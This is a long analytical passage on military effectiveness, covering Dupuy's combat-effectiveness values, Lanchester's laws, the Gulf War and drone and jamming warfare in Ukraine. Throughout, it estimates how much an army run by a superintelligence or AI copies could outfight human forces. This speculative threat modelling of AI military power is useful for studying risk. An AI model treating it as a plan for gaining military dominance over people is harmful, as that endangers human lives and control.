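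Historians have disputed Dupuy's larger claim that German soldiers consistently outfought the Western Allies. John Sloan Brown, an American army officer and historian, argued in the 1980s that Dupuy's sample contained too many of Germany's better divisions to represent the whole army. Keith Bonn made a related case in *When the Odds Were Even* (1994), which describes how the Americans beat the Germans in the Vosges mountains in late 1944, even though bad weather and steep ground removed much of the American advantage in aircraft and tanks.

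The 1991 figures partly support these critics. Eight of the ten American engagements from the Second World War were in Italy, including two from the first five days after the landing at Salerno. The four engagements from 1943 have an average German CEV of 1.51, while the six from 1944 average 1.04, which is close to equality. The Americans may have learned to fight better, the Germans may have declined, or both. The six engagements from 1944, with values from 0.68 to 1.59, are too few and too varied to determine which.

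The German advantage on the Eastern Front is much harder to dismiss, because it was above 1.5 in all 18 cases, across two wars and two Russian political systems.

### Losses at Kursk and in the Arab-Israeli wars

Casualty counts are a check on these figures because they do not depend on Dupuy's model. Christopher Lawrence compared both sides' losses in 49 division-level engagements from the battle of Kursk in July 1943. The Germans inflicted 41,405 casualties and suffered 10,173, a ratio of about four to one.

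Part of that could reflect who was attacking or who had more troops. The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* therefore separates the attacks in which the attacker did not greatly outnumber the defender. The table gives total troops and losses for all such attacks at Kursk and in the Arab-Israeli wars from 1956 to 1973.

| Attacker | Engagements | Attackers per defender | Attackers lost per defender lost |
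|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 12 | 1.02 | 3.92 |
| German | 21 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Arab | 2 | 0.95 | 3.87 |
| Israeli | 26 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

At nearly equal numbers, the Soviets lost about four soldiers for every German, whether the Soviets were attacking or defending. The Arab armies did about as badly against Israel, although there were only two Arab attacks at these odds. The Arab and Israeli armies had ground weapons of similar quality. At Kursk, the Germans tended to have air superiority, but in more than half of the engagements neither side had significant air support. So better equipment probably doesn't explain most of either difference.

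Loss exchange ratios also depend on how many casualties a commander will accept. *Capture Rate Study, Phase III* (Lawrence and Anderson 2000), a report for the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, describes Soviet commanders as obsessed with completing their missions. They pressed attacks that Arab commanders in 1973 would have stopped. The Soviets therefore had a worse exchange ratio when attacking, but they won some attacks with 1.3 to 2.5 times the defender's numbers, while no Arab attack in 1973 succeeded with less than a fourfold advantage.

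The better armies still needed enough troops. The Israelis attacked ten times while outnumbered and won seven. But of the five attacks they made with between half and four-fifths of the defender's numbers, three failed. Lawrence and Anderson doubt that the Germans or the Israelis had much chance of winning an attack with less than half the defender's numbers.

### The Gulf War and the battle of 73 Easting

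The most lopsided results come from the 1991 Gulf War. Lawrence and Anderson's database contains 16 Coalition attacks on Iraqi forces, and all of them succeeded. On average, the attackers suffered 15 casualties and the Iraqis 1,102, or about 73 Iraqis for each Coalition soldier.

However, about 93% of the Iraqi casualties were prisoners, and without them the ratio falls to about five to one. The real ratio of killed and wounded was probably higher, because the known Iraqi casualties are almost all prisoners and the rest are estimates.

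The Iraqis also attacked four times and failed each time. In the biggest attack, at Al Burqan airfield, they suffered an estimated 2,000 casualties. In the other three, with no air support on either side, they lost 669 soldiers to the Coalition's 82, a ratio of about eight to one. An Iraqi attack on the Israelis in 1973 had gone equally badly. Iraq's army was therefore poor before the Coalition's ground offensive began, and mass surrender then made its losses far worse. Lawrence and Anderson blame terrible morale, but they could not tell how much of it the month of bombing had caused.

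An AI army might also frighten human soldiers into surrendering, which could let it win with very few losses. This would not work against another army of machines.

About 240 of the Coalition's roughly 795,000 soldiers were killed in action in the 1991 Gulf War. Many observers attributed these low losses to new technology, but Biddle argued in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood* that technology had such a large effect only because the Iraqis made so many mistakes.

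His main example was the Battle of 73 Easting, where American cavalry ran into Iraq's Republican Guard on 26 February 1991. The American tanks had thermal sights that could find targets through blowing sand. Many Iraqi crews had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop American shells and made the vehicles easier to find. The Iraqis also posted too few lookouts to warn them that the Americans were coming.

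Analysts had reconstructed the battle in enough detail to refight it in a computer simulation. In some runs they took away American technology such as the thermal sights, and in others they corrected the Iraqi mistakes. Either change raised American losses sharply. Biddle concluded that American technology and Iraqi mistakes had multiplied each other's effects, a pattern he later described in *Military Power*.

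If he is right, a superintelligence's advantage would depend on its opponent. The same machines might destroy a careless army with almost no losses but struggle against one that dug in properly. The Battle of 73 Easting is one of the better examples of an attacker succeeding without much of the modern system's caution. The Americans could cross open desert there because the Iraqis, who had failed to use the system themselves, could do little to stop them.

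The simulation's results depend partly on its designers' assumptions about how often each side would see and hit the other. The Americans also had 5.7 times as many troops in the battle as the Iraqis, the highest ratio in Lawrence and Anderson's Gulf War data, so the low losses reflect more than skill and technology.

### How numbers can beat quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War era how numbers and quality trade off in a battle of aimed fire. He assumed that every unit can see the enemy, shoots at a constant rate and moves to a new target after each kill. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, sets out the equations. For A attackers and D defenders, with killing rates a and d:

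attacker's losses per minute = d × D

defender's losses per minute = a × A

These equations imply that the difference between a × A² and d × D² stays the same throughout the fight, which is known as the Lanchester square law. The side with the larger value wins, and the difference shows how much of it survives. Doubling the quality of a force's units only doubles its strength, whereas doubling their number quadruples it, because the force fires twice as many shots and each unit attracts half as much enemy fire.

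Quantity against quality is one of the four contests in the RAND report that Burdette led. ScienceBlog describes an example in which 300 excellent robotic fighters, each able to destroy nine enemies for every one lost, meet 950 simpler aircraft:

9 × 300² = 810,000

950² = 902,500

The 950 win. The difference is 92,500, so about 304 of them (its square root) survive when the last of the 300 goes down. Although each of the better aircraft started with a ninefold advantage, it destroyed only about two enemies on average before being shot down.

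The RAND researchers took the ninefold figure from a comparison of the Me 262, the German jet fighter of 1944–45, with the American propeller-driven P-51. They thought this was probably the greatest advantage in quality that anyone could expect over a capable opponent. Their argument for cheap aircraft also relies on their estimate that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that rate, 950 robots would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

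On these assumptions, an AI army would need to be 100 times better, machine for machine, to beat an enemy with ten times as many machines. Coordination might help it more by reducing the number of enemies it had to fight at once. If the 300 fighters could catch the 950 in two groups of 475, one after the other, they would destroy both and have about 200 left, without any improvement in their aircraft. A superintelligence might be very good at arranging such fights, although a capable enemy would try to keep its groups close enough to support each other.

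The square law also stops applying when neither side can aim and both fire into areas where they only roughly know the enemy's location. Losses then depend on the product of the two sides' numbers, and quality counts as much as quantity. Under these conditions, the 300 would beat the 950 with about 194 survivors.

Neither law describes real ground battles well. Fain tested them on 60 engagements from Italy in 1943 and 1944 by estimating an exponent that should be 0 under the square law, 1 under the law for unaimed fire, and in between for mixed fighting. The estimate was −0.59, which would mean that troops kill more effectively as they suffer losses. An earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 produced similarly odd results.

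When Fain replaced troop numbers with estimates of combat power, which accounted for weapons, terrain, fortifications and sometimes morale, the exponent rose to 0.47. That is within the expected range, but the calculation no longer tests Lanchester's claim about numbers. Fain concluded that tactics strongly influenced the results. Aircraft in open sky fit Lanchester's assumptions better than infantry in the Italian hills, so RAND's example may be a better guide to air battles than to ground combat.

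### Three measures that do not match

Dupuy's CEV and Lanchester's measure of quality are different quantities. A CEV multiplies the power of a whole force, so a CEV of 3 makes up for being outnumbered three to one. Under Lanchester's square law, overcoming the same odds takes units that are nine times as good. The Germans had a CEV of 2.85 against the Soviets, so by Dupuy's formula the Soviets needed 2.85 times as many troops to draw level. Treating 2.85 as a Lanchester quality would give only 1.7 times as many.

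A combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 2 generally produces a loss exchange ratio higher than two to one, according to the Dupuy Institute. Dupuy calculated Israel's CEV against the Egyptians as 1.75 in 1967 and 1.98 in 1973. In the 1973 engagements and one from 1968, taken together, Israel's opponents lost 3.7 soldiers for each Israeli lost.

If the square law held exactly, a CEV of 2 between equal forces would give an exchange ratio of four to one, which roughly fits the Israeli figures. The Kursk figures do not fit, because Hartley and colleagues' four values for that battle average 3.2, which would imply about ten to one, whereas Lawrence counted about four to one. An exact match would be surprising, since Hartley and colleagues used different engagements from Lawrence, with much larger forces. Still, converting one measure into another by a simple rule could give a result that is wrong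 by a factor of two or more.

### Do these figures limit a superintelligence?

The averages from Hartley and colleagues cover very unequal armies. Germany and Russia in 1914 differed greatly in industry, schooling and the competence of their officers, and in 1973 the Israeli and Egyptian armies had very different command practices. Yet none of the averages exceeds 3.2, and the highest value for a single battle is 5.5, for the Masurian Lakes in 1914. If such large differences between armies usually produced an advantage of two or three, even a very large improvement in planning and coordination might add less than people expect.

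With a CEV of 3, an AI army of 100,000 could match 300,000 equally well-armed humans in similar circumstances. That would not guarantee victory, since Germany lost the war against the Soviet Union despite having nearly as large an advantage.

But all of these armies were human, and even the best may have fallen far short of perfect execution. If AI copies had a CEV of 2.85 against the Germans of 1941–44, as those Germans had against the Soviets, the copies' CEV against the Soviets would be 2.85 × 2.85, or about 8. The historical record doesn't rule this out, because no army with those abilities has ever fought.

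The model could not have produced a value of 8, because its rules generally cap the CEV at 6. Hartley and colleagues comment that historical cases above 6 would probably be hard to find. The cap may be sensible for human armies, but because it is an assumption about them, it isn't evidence about a superintelligence.

A superintelligence might also gain much of its advantage in ways the CEV doesn't measure. Dupuy's formula treats surprise as a circumstance, so if AI planners repeatedly surprised the enemy, their army would win more often without its measured quality rising. The same would be true if they chose better ground, or if they designed better weapons, since the formula counts weapons as strength. A limit on quality would therefore not limit the army's total combat power.

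The residual could overstate or understate German skill. Some of the apparent skill may really be the effect of gas, better divisions or a mistaken allowance for terrain, so skill may have mattered less than the figures suggest. German skill may also have been higher than it seems, if the model underestimates the effect of the opponents' artillery and aircraft. Averaging over more battles would reduce the random errors but not any systematic error in the model.

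Forecasts outside the data have been fragile even for human armies. Hartley and colleagues found that electricity production per person was the best single predictor of their CEVs, and used it to estimate that American troops in the mid-1980s were about 1.8 times as effective as Soviet ones. Steel production had also been a strong predictor, but by then the Soviets made nearly twice as much steel per person as the Americans, so a forecast based on steel would have put the Soviets ahead. Predicting a superintelligence's performance from the same battles requires extrapolating much further.

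The Gulf War shows that exchange ratios have no obvious ceiling. In the attacks that Lawrence and Anderson recorded, the Coalition had 1.74 times as many troops as the Iraqis. If prisoners count as losses, the exchange ratio was 73 to one. Adjusted for troop numbers under Lanchester's square law, that ratio would make each Coalition soldier about 42 times as effective as an Iraqi, enough to offset being outnumbered 6.5 to one. Without prisoners, each would be about 2.8 times as effective, enough to offset being outnumbered 1.7 to one. How far a superintelligence could exceed past armies may therefore depend heavily on whether its opponents surrender.

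The historical record is more useful for judging particular claims than for setting a maximum. An AI army would not need a new kind of advantage to beat twice its number of equally well-armed humans, since Dupuy's estimates suggest the Israelis did the same. To beat ten times its number through quality alone, the army would need more than three times the largest average advantage that Hartley and colleagues found between any two armies.

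## What drone warfare in Ukraine shows about coordination and firepower

These estimates come from battles fought no later than 1991, long before armies could use small drones to watch a front line all day. Russia and Ukraine have both changed their weapons, training and organisation since 2022, so their war may show which changes help an army attack.

### The failed offensive of 2023

In the summer of 2023, Ukraine attacked in the south to reach the Sea of Azov and cut the land route between Russia and Crimea. Its troops retook some villages but never reached the sea. According to the Kyiv Post, Russia had seven months beforehand to build trenches, minefields, anti-vehicle ditches and concrete obstacles, which together formed one of the densest defensive systems in Europe since the Second World War.

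Some observers blamed poor coordination. Ukraine's new brigades had little time to train together, and their first attacks went badly. To cross a minefield under fire, engineers have to clear a lane while artillery suppresses the defenders and tanks wait close behind, and a mistake by any of them can stop the rest. If poor coordination was the main cause, a well-drilled army with the same equipment should have broken through, and Ukrainian attacks should have gone deeper as the troops gained experience.

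Others blamed the defences and the drones watching over them. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research group, explains the problem in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a 2025 RUSI field study. Sensors reveal an attacking force while it is still assembling, which gives the defender time to lay mines in its path. Precise weapons can destroy the mine-clearing vehicles before they reach the front, leaving the tanks no way through. Attackers who do get through use up supplies faster than trucks can bring more under fire. If these were the main causes, better training would have reduced Ukraine's losses without producing a breakthrough, and later attacks would have succeeded only where the defences were weak or the defender could not see.

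Biddle also emphasised the defences in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, arguing that the Russians had adopted the kind of deep, prepared defence that attackers have struggled to break for more than a century. Breakthroughs usually need a defender who is badly prepared, short of supplies or unwilling to fight, as the Russians were around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022. On this account, the offensive failed largely because the Russians had improved their own force employment.

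Ukraine broke through when it invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the war and often visits the front, told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that brigade commanders signed non-disclosure agreements and most of the soldiers thought they were going to defend. He said the Russian conscripts they surprised had good fortifications but few drones and no coherent defensive system. In April 2025, Ukraine attacked towards Kursk again with some of its best assault units, but without surprise, and ran into serious trouble.

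These two attacks fit the second explanation better, because even excellent units struggled once the enemy was ready. But Russia also had more drones by 2025, and nobody has repeated the 2023 offensive with well-trained brigades, so we don't know how much further such brigades would have got.

### The front in late 2026

Drones now make movement dangerous far behind both armies' forward positions. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, describes a band 16 to 32 kilometres deep along a front of more than 1,100 kilometres, where the vast majority of casualties occur. When Édouard Maurin fought near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025, the contested ground was still at most 1 or 2 kilometres deep. Watling found that by August it was usually about 15 kilometres deep.

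Vehicles can barely move within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry walk to their positions, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. On ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* in 2026, Lee said some had to walk 25 kilometres. He estimated Ukraine had only five or six infantry soldiers per kilometre of front. They live in holes under tree lines or in cellars, often for three to six months without relief, and the next position may be a kilometre away. Many have orders not to shoot unless a Russian comes within 20 or 30 metres, because firing would reveal their position to drones.

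Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, compares two positions that faced the same Russian assault. One was an open trench 80 metres long with bunkers. The first eight men his unit sent there were out of action within a day, and the next four within ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two hidden holes held out for ten days and inflicted dozens of casualties. The trench was vulnerable both because of its size and because the Russians already knew where it was. The six men survived mainly because the enemy couldn't easily see or hit them. They needed little coordination, and two radios were enough for it.

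Machines do most of the carrying. Large drones drop food, water and ammunition, while ground robots bring heavier loads and collect the wounded. RUSI reports that the robots' drivers sit in the brigade's rear, plan trips by day and make them at night. If an enemy drone appears, the robot stops or pulls into cover. The robots feel no fear and their drivers are in much less danger, but the army still hides the robots because it needs the cargo to arrive.

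Russian attackers advance in groups of one to five. They hold up thermal sheeting to hide their body heat, and a command post tracks them by drone and directs them by radio. Once past the Ukrainian positions, they hide and wait until enough others have arrived to attack.

Bad weather makes infiltration much easier. A Ukrainian officer cited in *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, a report from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said that 30 to 40 Russians could infiltrate the city in rain or fog, but no more than 10 in clear weather. The Russians presumably coordinated no better in fog, but the Ukrainians had more trouble seeing them and hitting them with drones. Because fog had both effects, the comparison cannot show whether the Ukrainians' loss of information or their loss of firepower mattered more.

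Advances are slow. Russia took an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025, according to ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Spread evenly along the front, that would be about 12 metres a day. Re: Russia put Russian losses at more than 400,000 killed and wounded, or roughly 100 for each square kilometre taken. In the first four months of 2026, the rate of advance fell to 2.9 square kilometres a day, not counting areas where Russian soldiers had only infiltrated.

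By November 2026, analysts disagreed about which side was gaining ground. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite an ISW estimate that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres overall. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, counts a net Russian loss in each of the six weeks to 30 November. The two armies' positions are intermingled, so analysts can reasonably draw the front line in different places.

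### What the drone casualty figures measure

In 2025 Lee asked more than 15 Ukrainian battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what share of casualties drones were causing. The most common answer was 80%, and answers ranged from 75% to 95%. One brigade commander estimated that artillery had caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023. If he was right, drones were not yet the main cause of casualties when Ukraine's offensive failed, although they were already helping artillery find targets.

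Lee considers 80% a decent estimate but warns against relying on it. Brigade commanders don't see every casualty, such as those from rocket strikes far behind the front. Artillery also helps drones kill, and this help is left out if each casualty is attributed only to the last weapon used. For example, shells strip the leaves and branches from a tree line, and a drone can then drop grenades on the soldiers underneath.

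Drones' share of casualties also depends on how the enemy attacks. Shelling one or two soldiers wastes ammunition, so armies usually attack them with drones instead. When North Korean troops fighting for Russia attacked in platoon-sized groups in Kursk, Ukrainian artillery inflicted such heavy casualties that the troops switched to attacking in squads. Drones may therefore cause most of the casualties partly because the threat of artillery has already made soldiers spread out.

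Soldiers in Ukraine now rarely shoot one another. The head surgeon of the Ukrainian corps holding the Pokrovsk area told Lee that small arms caused only about 2% of its casualties. The modern system relied on infantry to suppress the enemy with their own weapons while others moved. In Ukraine, drones and artillery do most of the suppression, and much of the infantry's job is to hide, watch and hold ground.

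### Biddle's argument and the case for a revolution

Biddle argued in "Back in the Trenches", a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that new technology had changed the results of fighting in Ukraine much less than it seemed. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half the tanks they had started with in the first year and a half of the war. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 alone, and Britain lost 98% in four days at Amiens in 1918, yet few people then called the tank obsolete.

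Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, aimed with the help of drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred shells, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He argued that the rise was gradual because armies had responded to better weapons with more dispersion, cover and concealment. He based the estimate for Ukraine on the Ukrainian government's count of Russian casualties and assumed that artillery caused 85% of them.

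Neither measure works as well for the later fighting. Casualties per shell are a poor measure of lethality once drones do most of the killing, and tank losses can fall because armies stop sending tanks forward. RUSI reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance saw 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front in May 2023, but only 23 within 70 kilometres of the whole front in the first 24 days of August 2025. Russia has since used more tanks. The drop supports Biddle's point that armies adapt, but it shows that adapting can mean giving up an important weapon.

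Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst, argues that the war has "revolutionized the close fight". According to Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, he says that mass-produced drones are replacing artillery, almost no movement goes unobserved and tanks play a smaller role. Defense.info's own commentary warns that a change in close combat along a static front is not necessarily a reason for every army to reorganise.

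An article in War on the Rocks suggests that drones may dominate partly because the armies are weak in other ways. It draws on the historian Jeremy Black's argument that medieval cavalry dominated because states could no longer produce disciplined infantry. By the same reasoning, drones might matter less against an army with enough trained infantry, artillery and aircraft. Ukraine did turn to drones partly because it lacked soldiers and shells, but nobody has tested a fully equipped army against this many drones.

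Biddle and his critics mostly disagree about how large a change must be to count as a revolution. Both accept that troops in the open are in great danger and must hide or disperse. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) notes that armies were already struggling to advance quickly before drones dominated the front, and that drones have since made deep breakthroughs much harder. This supports Biddle's claim that better weapons increase the penalty for exposure. It is less clear that good force employment still lets an attacker move, as it did in 1918.

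### How combined-arms attacks still succeed

RUSI found a small number of Ukrainian units that had learned to attack successfully under drones. Watling combined their officers' accounts into seven phases, which usually take five to ten days in total:

1. Survey: destroy the enemy's reconnaissance drones, then find its guns, drone pilots, jammers and supply routes.
2. Isolate: destroy those supporting weapons, crater the roads and lay mines from the air to cut off supplies.
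3. Degrade: find and strike the defenders' command posts, ammunition and fighting positions.
4. Fix: keep small attack drones overhead so that the defenders dare not move.
5. Suppress: fire artillery, rockets and robot-mounted guns while jamming enemy drones.
6. Close and destroy: send in infantry with armoured vehicles and clear the positions with grenades.
7. Consolidate: bring in fresh infantry, who dig new positions instead of occupying the old ones.

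Ukrainian officers estimate that attackers who succeed using this method lose about 5% of their force on favourable ground and 10% on difficult ground. Attackers who fail without it can lose up to 50%. Comparing successes with failures exaggerates the method's effect. Its users can also call off an attack at any phase if conditions worsen, so some likely heavy defeats are not counted. Even so, a difference this large suggests that good coordination matters a great deal, even under constant observation.

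The suppression phase is especially hard to coordinate. Jamming the enemy's drones also disrupts the attackers' own, so artillery has to take over much of the killing just as the infantry advance. A vehicle's jammer can even block its own platoon's radios. Units that get the timing wrong may hit their own side. Copies of an AI could probably manage this timing much better than human staffs.

They could not remove every delay. Each of the first three phases takes a day or two. Better software might find the targets in minutes, but a position that has been cut off weakens only as its defenders use up their ammunition, food and batteries. Attackers may also wait for bad weather or for the times of day when thermal cameras work poorly because soldiers and the ground are at similar temperatures.

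Armour remains useful because it is hard to destroy. A suitably modified vehicle can survive 10 to 15 hits from first-person-view drones, which are small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Vehicles also draw fire away from the infantry, and their guns help clear defended positions. RUSI says that brigades use tanks in platoons because larger groups are very hard to supply. Better coordination could make each platoon more effective, but someone would still have to deliver its fuel and replacement armour.

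### Why Ukraine gained the advantage in 2026

In April 2026 Russia lost 116 square kilometres more than it gained. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces had retaken more than 1,200 square kilometres that year by 6 December, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian forces have reclaimed over 1,200 square kilometers in 2026* (2026). That is much less than the 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres Russia took in 2025, but momentum had clearly shifted.

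In *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026) link the change to Ukraine's growing use of drones at all ranges. Lee thinks the most important recent development is cheap drones that can hit targets 50 to 100 kilometres or more behind the front. One of them, the American-made Hornet, costs less than $5,000 and has a range of 150 kilometres. Lee says Ukrainian intelligence had long known where many Russian command posts and air-defence systems were, but Ukraine had few weapons that could reach them. The main obstacle in those cases was a lack of firepower, so better planning or more information would not have been enough.

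Ukraine had also reorganised its army into corps in 2025. Each corps controlled about five brigades, while the temporary headquarters used earlier had sometimes controlled 20. That August, the defence ministry required every unit to use Delta, software that combines drone video and other sensor data into a shared picture. ISW credits Ukrainian staffs with planning better and weakening Russian forces before attacking. It also gives some credit to Russia's loss of access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, and to Russian casualties, which had exceeded recruitment since December 2025.

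The clearest example is Operation Vivaldi, which Ukraine's 3rd Corps began north of Lyman in May. *An Overture to Victory* (Rose, 2026) says the corps received two extra drone brigades. Their drones attacked river crossings and supply routes, so Russian units ran short of the people, parts and power needed to fly their own drones. The Ukrainians also killed experienced pilots from Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, and Russia withdrew the unit from the area.

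With fewer Russian drones overhead, Ukrainian vehicles could move again. Armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, according to an ISW assessment reported in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026). In *Armored assaults aren't dead*, Axe (2026) writes that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry in armoured trucks still had to take and hold the ground.

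*Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026) reports that Ukrainian troops took more than a month to capture Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometres. They had to cross a dense minefield and then a river. The first group of three soldiers barely made it, and the next two groups turned back after setting off mines. Those who crossed waded through the water and later built a crossing from logs. Other troops slipped behind the Russian positions to cut off the defenders' escape.

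By 14 October, the operation had retaken 277 square kilometres, or a little under 2 a day. Rose thinks the operation shows how Ukraine could achieve a large breakthrough. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) disagrees. It argues that the available videos show months of attrition followed by small groups infiltrating 10 to 15 kilometres, much as in other recent attacks. Participants say they used a new tactic but will not describe it. The slow pace supports Meduza's reading, although a secret tactic could still matter elsewhere.

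The effects of better organisation and more firepower are hard to separate here because the 3rd Corps had both one of Ukraine's best staffs and the extra drone brigades. Russia's experience suggests that both mattered. In 2025 Russia's Rubicon also struck deep behind the front to cut off Ukrainian units, but the Russians relied on slow attacks on foot and took 22 months to capture Pokrovsk. The new drones probably explain more of Ukraine's improvement, since they let it hit known targets that it previously could not reach. Organisation then affected how much ground its units could gain from those strikes.

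### How much perfect coordination could add

AI copies would remove several human limits visible in this war. Most Ukrainian units lack the training or resources to attack in seven phases, and RUSI recommends sending officers from good headquarters to weaker ones to spread the method. Copies would not need to be taught the method, and they could avoid the loss of quality that ISW thinks Rubicon suffered when it expanded quickly. They would also end the shortage of drone pilots. Lee says an assault group of four to eight soldiers may need four drone teams, and an attack drone team usually has four people.

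But better coordination would also make firepower more dangerous. Watling saw Ukrainian drone operators spot far more targets than they could hit. If AI copies flew the drones, they could hit more of those targets, as long as factories supplied enough drones. Any army facing them would have even more reason to hide.

A perfectly coordinated attacker might exploit the defender's weaknesses much faster. Human commanders used fog to get 30 or 40 soldiers into Pokrovsk, but an AI could prepare attacks along the whole front and launch them wherever the weather turned bad. If it had worked ten times as fast as the 3rd Corps, it would have retaken the same 277 square kilometres in about two weeks. That would transform the war, even if its machines still moved from cover to cover. The war doesn't show whether that speed is possible, because no published account separates delays caused by planning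 from those caused by mines, the river and waiting for Russian supplies to run out.

Attack drones already depart from the modern system by flying across open ground without cover. Armies accept heavy losses among them because they are cheap. The drones can kill soldiers and cut roads, but they cannot occupy a village. Armed ground robots might eventually do so, although Lee reports that their cameras shake and they often lose their control signals. A superintelligence on board could solve much of that. Neither army has yet had enough armed robots to attack in the open and replace the losses, so it is still untested whether ground forces could also do without cover.

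## How jamming limits coordination in the field

Two AI copies with the same training and plan begin to know different things once their sensors start working. A minute into an attack, one may have seen a mine in the road while the other has seen an empty field, and neither can deduce what the other saw. They have to exchange messages, which they would do mostly by radio. An enemy would try to stop them with electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an opponent through its radio, radar and navigation signals.

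Jamming can do more harm to an army that relies on many small machines. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine*, an article about forces built from cheap, specialised parts, notes that such a force can easily replace a lost part but needs more communication to keep its parts working together.

### How much a jammed radio can carry

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every radio channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably:

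C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency band in hertz. S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power there, including any jamming.

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, a 1-megahertz channel can carry about 6.7 megabits per second. If jamming cuts the ratio to 0.1, the same channel can carry only about 0.14 megabits per second, a loss of 98%.

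The effect of that loss depends on who is using the channel. A human pilot steers by video, which might take 2 megabits per second, so the jammed channel could not support even one pilot. But an AI on board could watch the video itself and transmit only its conclusions. If the type, position and time of a sighting fit into 200 bits, the jammed channel could still carry nearly 700 sightings a second. Copies of the AI could therefore keep coordinating under jamming that would stop human pilots. In practice they would exchange fewer sightings, because real radios fall short of Shannon's maximum and many machines would share the channel. Stronger jamming would cut the capacity further.

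A superintelligence could not exceed the maximum data rate for a given bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio, but it could try to improve both. It could use a wider band, which forces the jammer to spread its power more thinly, or aim its antennas more precisely. The formula assumes that the jamming is as random as noise. If a receiver could predict the jammer's signal, it could subtract some of it.

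In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a nearby transmitter drowns out an equally powerful one further away. If a machine's headquarters is 10 kilometres away and an enemy jammer of the same power is 1 kilometre away, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the orders. A 1-megahertz channel could then carry only about 14 kilobits per second. But a signal of the same power from another machine 100 metres away would arrive 100 times stronger than the jamming, and the two machines could exchange the full 6.7 megabits per second.

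Jamming tends to cut long links before short ones, and it hurts attackers more than defenders because attackers move away from their own headquarters and towards the enemy's jammers. Dispersion also weakens links. If an army spreads over ten times the area, each signal reaches the next unit with a tenth of the power.

Machines could instead pass messages from neighbour to neighbour. At the 1973 spacing of 187 metres, a report would need about 53 hops to travel 10 kilometres. Each hop might be reliable, but it would also give the enemy another transmission to detect.

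Transmitting reveals a unit's position because radio waves also reach the enemy's receivers. A receiver that can measure a signal's direction gives a line on the map, and a second receiver elsewhere gives another line that crosses the first at the transmitter's position. Shorter and weaker transmissions are harder to locate. A jammer also reveals its position, since it needs a strong signal to work.

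A machine that only listens gives the enemy no signal to locate, so a headquarters could broadcast orders to hidden machines at little risk to them. But the machines could not report back without exposing themselves. For an army of copies, reports matter more than orders, because each copy could work out most of its orders from the shared plan but would need reports to learn what the others had seen.

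### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming has destroyed or diverted large numbers of drones on both sides. RUSI researchers estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly to jamming, and that Russia had about one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front (Unmanned Airspace, *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*). In late 2024, the share of Russian long-range drones lost to Ukrainian jamming reached 45%, according to an ISW study (Ukrinform, *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*).

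Jamming does more than make drones crash. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit whose maps show Russian drones detouring around its jammer after it arrived, which shortens their effective range. The unit also learned how some drones were programmed to react when they lost their signal, and used this to keep them circling until they ran out of fuel. Copies of an AI could be tricked in the same way if they all reacted to jamming predictably and identically, but a superintelligence would probably notice and vary its reactions.

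Jamming has helped lower the hit rate of satellite-guided weapons. US-supplied GMLRS rockets hit their targets nearly 70% of the time in 2022, about 30% in 2023–24 and often only 8% in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukraine needed an average of 1.4 rockets per hit at the 70% rate and 12.5 at the 8% rate. Better Russian air defence also contributed to the fall, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Vulnerable industries and the Soviet legacy* (2026).

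The American Excalibur artillery shell is clearer evidence, since shells are much harder to shoot down. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal cited confidential Ukrainian assessments that fewer than 10% of the shells were hitting their targets before Ukraine stopped using them in 2023. When guided weapons miss this often, an army needs far more of them to destroy the same target, however well it has coordinated the attack.

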